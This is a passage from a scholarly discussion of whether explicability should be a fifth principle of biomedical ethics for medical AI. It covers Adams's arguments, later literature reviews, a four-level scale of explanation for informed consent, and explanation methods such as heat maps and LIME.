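Adams wants explicability to be a principle in the full sense. He calls the position of Ursin, Cortese and their colleagues the "reductionist critique", because they reduce explicability to the existing four principles, and he thinks they require principles to be too general. Beauchamp has described principles as "the most general normative standards of conduct". But in the earlier form of principlism, as Adams presents it, the four were mid-level principles. They stood between abstract moral theories and clinical decisions, and they were justified because people with different theories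 could agree on them. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept non-maleficence, though the utilitarian opposes needless injury because it causes suffering and the Kantian because it treats a person as a mere thing.

Adams argues that explicability can qualify as a principle in the same way. He says that, on any plausible theory, professionals must understand what they are working with if others are to hold them responsible, and it is reckless for them to use a tool they know they cannot understand.

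The case of paracetamol suggests that the second claim is too strong. Cheon thinks people can justifiably trust a drug like this if it has proved safe and effective and they know when to take it. Doctors need to understand how well a tool works and where it fails, which is different from understanding how it reaches each result.

Adams's mid-level standard may also let in too many principles. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree on truthfulness and confidentiality, and both norms guide everyday medical decisions. If that is enough to make a norm a principle, there should be at least six principles even without explicability. Childress and Beauchamp had not returned to the earlier theory and still defended "common-morality principlism" in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021). Adams says he is only widening the idea of what may count as a principle, not insisting on the older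 version. That permits a fifth principle but does not show that medicine needs one.

He takes his model from DeMarco's *Principlism and moral dilemmas* (2005), which proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to the four. Under this principle, people should look for ways in which basic moral values can strengthen each other. When two principles threaten to conflict, a doctor should try to prevent the conflict rather than choose one and apologise for neglecting the other. For instance, if a patient's need for an interpreter seems to clash with her wish for privacy, the clinic could find an interpreter from outside her community.

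Adams quotes DeMarco's view that mutuality is about the other four principles and therefore "not derivable from them". He thinks explicability is similar, because it sets out conditions for fulfilling the four. The comparison shows that a principle can support other principles without contradiction, which answers part of Cortese and colleagues' objection. It gives weaker support to the claim that explicability can't be derived from the four. Mutuality may add something because none of the four alone requires a doctor to reconcile it with the others, whereas respect for autonomy already requires a doctor to explain what the patient needs to know.

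Adams's best example is a model that estimates which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that a hospital can decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they survived more often in the data, but they did so only because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model would send these patients home. Someone who knows about lungs could spot this error and have the model retrained. Adams is more concerned about other errors that might remain hidden. He thinks a doctor who knew of this possibility and still used the model would act irresponsibly, regardless of what happened to the asthma patients. Someone who accepts only the four principles can agree, because non-maleficence also forbids exposing patients to unreasonable risks, including risks that nobody has measured.

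### Are doctors black boxes too?

Adams expects a different objection, which he sets out as a syllogism. If explicability is a principle, then any medical decision that is unintelligible and unaccountable violates principlism. Clinicians regularly make such decisions. So if explicability is a principle, clinicians regularly violate principlism.

The second premise has some support. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from what caused them, and an experienced radiologist may sense that a scan is wrong before being able to say why. Adams finds the conclusion unacceptable because ordinary medicine would violate a principle meant for AI. Limiting the principle to machines would avoid this, but critics could then complain of a double standard.

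Adams answers by rejecting the second premise. Even if doctors cannot report their own reasons, other people can often find them in the doctors' surroundings. Clinicians absorb shared norms while they train, and those norms help to explain what they later do by habit. A colleague might explain a request for a follow-up scan by pointing to the department's usual practice for nodules of that size. Adams sees no reason why an explanation must come from the person who made the decision. He thinks AI systems cannot reliably be explained this way, because they do not acquire their patterns through norms that people have reflected on and accepted.

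This works for routine decisions but less well for perception. Knowing where a radiologist trained does not explain why she noticed one grey patch out of hundreds. Adams's own pneumonia case also weakens the contrast, since people explained the model's strange rule by looking at its surroundings, namely how the hospital had treated asthma patients. But they could do so only because they knew the rule, and they might never have found it in a more opaque model.

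The objection is less of a problem for those who derive explicability from the four principles, because they don't need a separate standard for machines. Respect for autonomy already requires doctors to explain their recommendations, whether or not they use AI, and how much they must explain depends on what the patient needs to know.

### An invented example: two missed cancers

Suppose a hospital has to choose between an opaque program and an explainable one for reading scans. Among 1,000 scans, 50 show cancer. Radiologists find 47 of the cancers with the opaque program and 45 with the explainable one. The programs cost the same and produce the same number of false alarms. Much larger trials have confirmed both detection rates, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

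The explainable program misses five cancers and the opaque one misses three. These counts are for radiologists working with the software, so they already account for any errors that the explanations helped to catch. Beneficence and non-maleficence therefore favour the opaque program.

Autonomy is a reason to choose the explainable program, since explanations would help patients understand and question their results. But the hospital can tell patients the opaque program's error rate without explaining individual results, and many patients would probably prefer the program that misses fewer cancers. As for justice, the hospital can check the opaque program for unfairness by comparing missed cancers across groups of patients. On these facts, a person who applies the four principles would probably choose the opaque program, though one who gave great weight to patients' understanding could decide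 otherwise.

Whether a five-principle reasoner disagrees depends on what the fifth principle does. Let m be the moral weight of one missed cancer, e the weight that the four principles give to having explanations, and x any further weight that explicability has in its own right. The four-principle reasoner prefers the explainable program if e > 2m, and the five-principle reasoner prefers it if e + x > 2m. Their verdicts differ only when

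e < 2m < e + x.

If m = 10, e = 15 and x = 6, the four-principle reasoner compares 15 with 20 and chooses the opaque program, while the five-principle reasoner compares 21 with 20 and chooses the explainable one. If the explainable program missed three extra cancers instead of two, both reasoners would choose the opaque one. Nobody has such numbers, and principlists do not add up scores, but the example shows that a disagreement would have to come from x.

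If explicability only enables the other principles, x should be zero, because its contribution to consent is already part of e and adding it again would count the same benefit twice. The two reasoners then reach the same verdict. For x to be greater than zero, explanations must matter in some way that the four principles do not cover, and a defender of the fifth principle has to say what it is.

A fifth principle could also be a strict requirement rather than one consideration to weigh against others. Adams summarises the five-principle view as saying that a doctor should use AI models only if they are explicable. Taken literally, this rules out the opaque program even if the alternative would miss 20 more cancers. Cheon's version is more flexible. He accepts that accuracy may justifiably come first in diagnosis because errors there can have severe consequences, so on these figures he could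 side with the four-principle reasoner.

Under DeMarco's mutuality principle, the hospital would look for a way to avoid choosing between the two programs. It could run both on every scan and have radiologists follow up whatever either one helped them find. They would then catch at least 47 of the 50 cancers, and possibly all of them if the programs miss different ones, but there would be more false alarms.

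## How was the paper cited and followed up?

Ursin and Timmermann, two of the paper's three authors, returned to the subject with three new colleagues in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023). They cite the earlier paper to support their case against a fifth principle, crediting it with the claim that explicability is mostly a means of serving the other four principles, for instance by helping to avoid harm. Adams made the paper a main target in his defence of explicability as a fifth principle.

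In their 2025 review, Blackman and Veerapen quote *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* three times, always to support those who think that medical AI has to be explainable. The paper's subtitle would not lead readers to expect this use.

### Quoted in favour of explainability

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases on 1 May 2024 and analysed 34 publications from 25 journals. They judged whether each supported or opposed the claim that clinical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over time. They then sorted quotations into nine themes and paired arguments with rebuttals, so that the writers seem to answer each other.

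On informed consent, opponents of requiring explicability say that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits, much as the leaflet in a box of pills lists side effects. Blackman and Veerapen counter this by quoting the view of Ursin, Timmermann and Steger that respecting patients as autonomous takes "a dialogue seeking mutual understanding". On justice, they quote the paper's argument about discrimination, which concerns patients whose questions go unanswered. Aranovich and Matulionyte reply that patients have a right to know which technology a doctor uses and what its risks, benefits and costs are, but not how it works. On doctors' duties, Blackman and Veerapen quote the paper's argument for asking manufacturers for explicable systems. Pierce and colleagues reply that accuracy is a sufficient basis for using a system responsibly.

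The quotations on consent and justice do not quite fit the debate. Blackman and Veerapen define software as explainable if the patient or the people treating her can understand why it reached its result, whereas Ursin, Timmermann and Steger were writing about what doctors owe patients. A radiologist might have the dialogue they describe by telling a patient what the software looks for, how often it is wrong and what the radiologist saw on the scan. Only the quotation about manufacturers is clearly a call for different software.

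Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explainability is not necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision and treats the software's output as one piece of evidence. But they think procedural fairness and European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide on their own.

In support, Blackman and Veerapen compare a black-box result with an idiopathic diagnosis, where the cause of the condition is unknown. They cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors also diagnose some conditions by ruling out all the others. Blackman and Veerapen found no one in the literature worrying about informed consent in these cases, and they suspect a double standard when critics worry about it only for AI.

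This comparison overlooks the difference between asking why a patient is ill and asking why the doctor thinks so. A doctor who makes an idiopathic diagnosis cannot say what caused the illness but can go through the test results that led to the diagnosis. When black-box software reports a tumour, doctors may know a good deal about what causes such tumours, but nobody can say what in the scan led to the report. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger also care about the reasons behind a diagnosis, because they think patients may want to know how doctors assessed their condition. The comparison is therefore an argument against demanding a cause for every illness, but not against asking for those reasons.

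Blackman and Veerapen also argue that when software recommends a treatment, a doctor with no other evidence cannot judge the software's explanation either, so she has to rely on its track record as she would with a black box. But the COVID-19 detector's heat maps looked wrong even to people who did not know the right answer.

Even if there is a double standard, doctors could remove it by explaining more in the rest of medicine. Ursin and colleagues suggest something like this in the sequel. They concede that their demands on doctors are high, but would rather use them to re-examine established practices than relax them for AI.

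### Demanding explanations without a fifth principle

The paper argues against the principle of explicability but still supplies arguments for explaining AI, because explaining, like truthfulness, can be a binding duty that follows from the four principles.

In *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, Herzog (2022) starts from Floridi's broad notion of explicability, which includes accountability, and argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness. Someone who recognises only the four principles could accept all of this, since each benefit falls under one of them.

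Ranking explicability higher also does not guarantee more explanation. Accuracy can outweigh Cheon's duty, so a person who rejects the fifth principle can demand more explanation in a given case than Cheon does.

### One sequel, two verdicts

A second review, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt's *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), appeared a few months before Blackman and Veerapen's. They searched three databases for arguments about AI that supports medical decisions and kept 44 publications from 1,662 results. They classed 17, including Adams's paper, as requiring explainability by default and the other 27 as not doing so. In ten of the 27, whether explainability is required depends on the context.

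Freyer and colleagues do not cite the 2022 paper, possibly because it left the necessary degree of explainability to further research, and they included only publications that state what minimum, if any, is ethically required. They do include the 2023 sequel, as one of ten publications in which the requirement depends on context. Blackman and Veerapen, however, quote the sequel in favour of explainability.

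Both readings have a basis in the text. The sequel says that physicians should have access to the reasons for an algorithm's result, because the result may support or contradict their own judgement. Blackman and Veerapen quote this sentence. But the sequel also says that doctors need not give every patient a full explanation, which fits Freyer and colleagues' classification. A tally of publications for and against explainability therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer is asking about explanations for doctors or for patients.

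Freyer and colleagues think EU law conflicts with the context-dependent view. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems, including medical ones, must be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Freyer and colleagues take this to mean that the software must either be simple enough to understand or come with a method for explaining its results. That may read too much into the phrase, since a radiologist can correctly interpret "87% likely to be malignant" if she knows how often such estimates turn out to be right, even if she does not know how the network produced this one.

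In *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective*, Nasir, Siddiqui and Ahmed (2025) still propose explicability as a fifth principle. They write that the four principles "adapt fairly well" to AI in healthcare, but that a comparison with other principles for AI shows the need for explicability as well. They follow Floridi and do not cite Ursin, Timmermann and Steger. They also do not say what explicability requires that the other four principles leave out, so they do not answer the main objection to adding it.

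### How much explanation is enough?

The sequel takes up the question the first paper left open. Ursin and Timmermann wrote it with the medical ethicist Sabine Salloch and two computer scientists, Felix Lindner and Timo Ropinski. They start from what German law and medical ethics require for informed consent, ask what AI adds to those requirements, and answer with a four-level scale.

| Level | Question | Doctor's obligation |
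|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | not to deceive the patient |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | to communicate the general risks of AI |
| Interpretability | How does this specific system work? | to identify its risks for this patient or for groups of patients |
| Explainability | Why did the system reach this particular decision? | to be prepared to challenge or defend the decision |

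Suppose software helps to read a woman's chest X-ray. At the level of disclosure, the doctor tells her so, since pretending that a person did all the work would be deceptive. At the level of intelligibility, the doctor adds that such software learns from example images and can pick up their biases, and that people tend to trust machines too readily. Interpretability concerns the product the hospital bought. If it recognises only 15 diseases, it will miss any others, and if its developers trained it only on images of white men, it may work less well for her. Explainability concerns what in her own image led to the result. Ursin had earlier helped to draw up a checklist, published in 2021, of what to tell patients when AI examines their eyes for damage from diabetes.

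Ursin and colleagues require disclosure in every case. Doctors should be able to offer the other three levels, but they don't have to go through all of them with every patient. How far they go depends on two considerations, the first of which is what the patient wants to know. Someone who understands computers but not medicine may want to know about the program but not the details of the finding, while a retired nurse may want only the medical reasons.

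The second is how much is at stake, which depends on how invasive the treatment is, whether it is reversible and how it could affect the patient's quality of life. If a finding of lung cancer would lead to surgery or chemotherapy, the doctor should offer all four levels. Beyond a certain point, the doctor does not owe the patient more detail, and giving it can take up time that other patients need.

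Their example of a low-stakes use, for which they consider disclosure enough, is software that estimates a person's age from an X-ray. This is a poor example because some authorities use such X-rays to decide whether a young asylum seeker counts as a child, and an error can change that person's life even if no medical treatment follows. The criteria would work better if they covered the consequences of a result outside medicine.

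The sequel also uses "explicability" more broadly than the 2022 paper, in which Ursin, Timmermann and Steger reserved the word for the demanding task of making a result understandable. In the sequel, it covers all four levels, and the lowest requires only that the doctor mention the software. A doctor who does no more than that has provided some explicability by the sequel's definition, but only transparency by the earlier one.

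The line between interpretability and explainability matters most for the dispute over black boxes. Ursin and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which someone can predict a model's output by understanding its inner workings, which sounds impossible for most deep networks. But the information they want patients to receive at this level is much easier to supply:

- what data about the patient the system uses, and where they come from
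- what the training data were like, who labelled them and how
- how accurate the system is, and how its developers tested this
- how much of the decision the software makes, and that the physician is responsible for the final diagnosis

A hospital can provide all of this for a black box. Many opponents of an explainability requirement ask for much the same information and call it transparency. If interpretability means this list, the two sides mainly disagree about the fourth level.

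That level is also only partly useful for consent, because the software can produce reasons for a result only after it has read the scan. Those reasons can help a patient decide about surgery, but they come too late to help her decide whether AI should read the scan. For that decision, she has to rely on the lower levels.

### Can software provide the explanations?

Ursin and colleagues also ask whether developers can meet these demands. The simplest method they describe, K-nearest neighbours, satisfies the three levels above disclosure. The program stores labelled scans. When a new scan arrives, it finds the K most similar stored scans and gives the new one the label most of them have. With K = 5, if four of the five closest scans show cancer, the program labels the new scan as cancer, and the doctor can show the patient all five. But such programs are less accurate than deep neural networks.

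For deep networks, developers can add a heat map or another explanation afterwards. One method greys out parts of an image and checks whether the network changes its answer. If it no longer reports cancer when a patch is greyed out, that patch mattered. Ursin and colleagues describe a study of hip fractures in which physicians rated heat maps at 4.4 out of 10, written explanations at 7.0 and the two together at 8.8. They take this as evidence that software should give written explanations too, though the ratings measure only what physicians liked.

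*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Elisabeth Hildt, lists the 2022 paper among its references and discusses a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by the severity of dementia. Each was more than 82% accurate. The researchers then used a program called LIME, which imitates a network's behaviour around a single case with a simpler model, to find out which brain regions had influenced the results. The regions overlapped only partly from one network to the next. A doctor telling a patient why the software suspected Alzheimer's disease would therefore have given a different answer depending on which network the hospital used.

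This is a problem for the sequel's scale, because Alzheimer's is a diagnosis serious enough that patients should get the fullest explanation. Ursin and colleagues do not say whether a doctor should give up a more accurate tool if the only available explanation is unreliable.

Hildt also describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that avoids much of this difficulty. It combines a model trained on patient data with rules based on national guidelines and interviews with a clinician. If the two disagree, or if the rules find signs of several conditions, the tool refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. It was about 94–95% accurate in clinical tests. The doctor can tell the patient which questionnaire and interview scores counted, and these are reasons a psychiatrist would give anyway. Hildt notes that the rules came from only one expert, who may have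 had personal quirks. Rules are also easier to write for questionnaire scores than for the pixels of a scan.

In other cases, the patient cannot receive an explanation. Hildt discusses emergency-call software like the program in Robbins's example, which outperformed human operators. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received the software's alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. Hildt thinks they may have ignored the alerts partly because the software gave no reasons. No study has tested this, and the many false alarms may also have put them off. Since a caller in an emergency cannot discuss levels of explicability, an explanation would have to be for the dispatcher and take only a second or two to read.

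Hildt concludes that how much explanation is useful depends on the tool and the setting, and that there is little evidence so far about what doctors and patients need. Blackman and Veerapen cite a study of two citizens' juries as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones. Two juries are limited evidence, but if most patients feel the same way, doctors who ask them how much they want to know may find that many are content with disclosure and an error rate.
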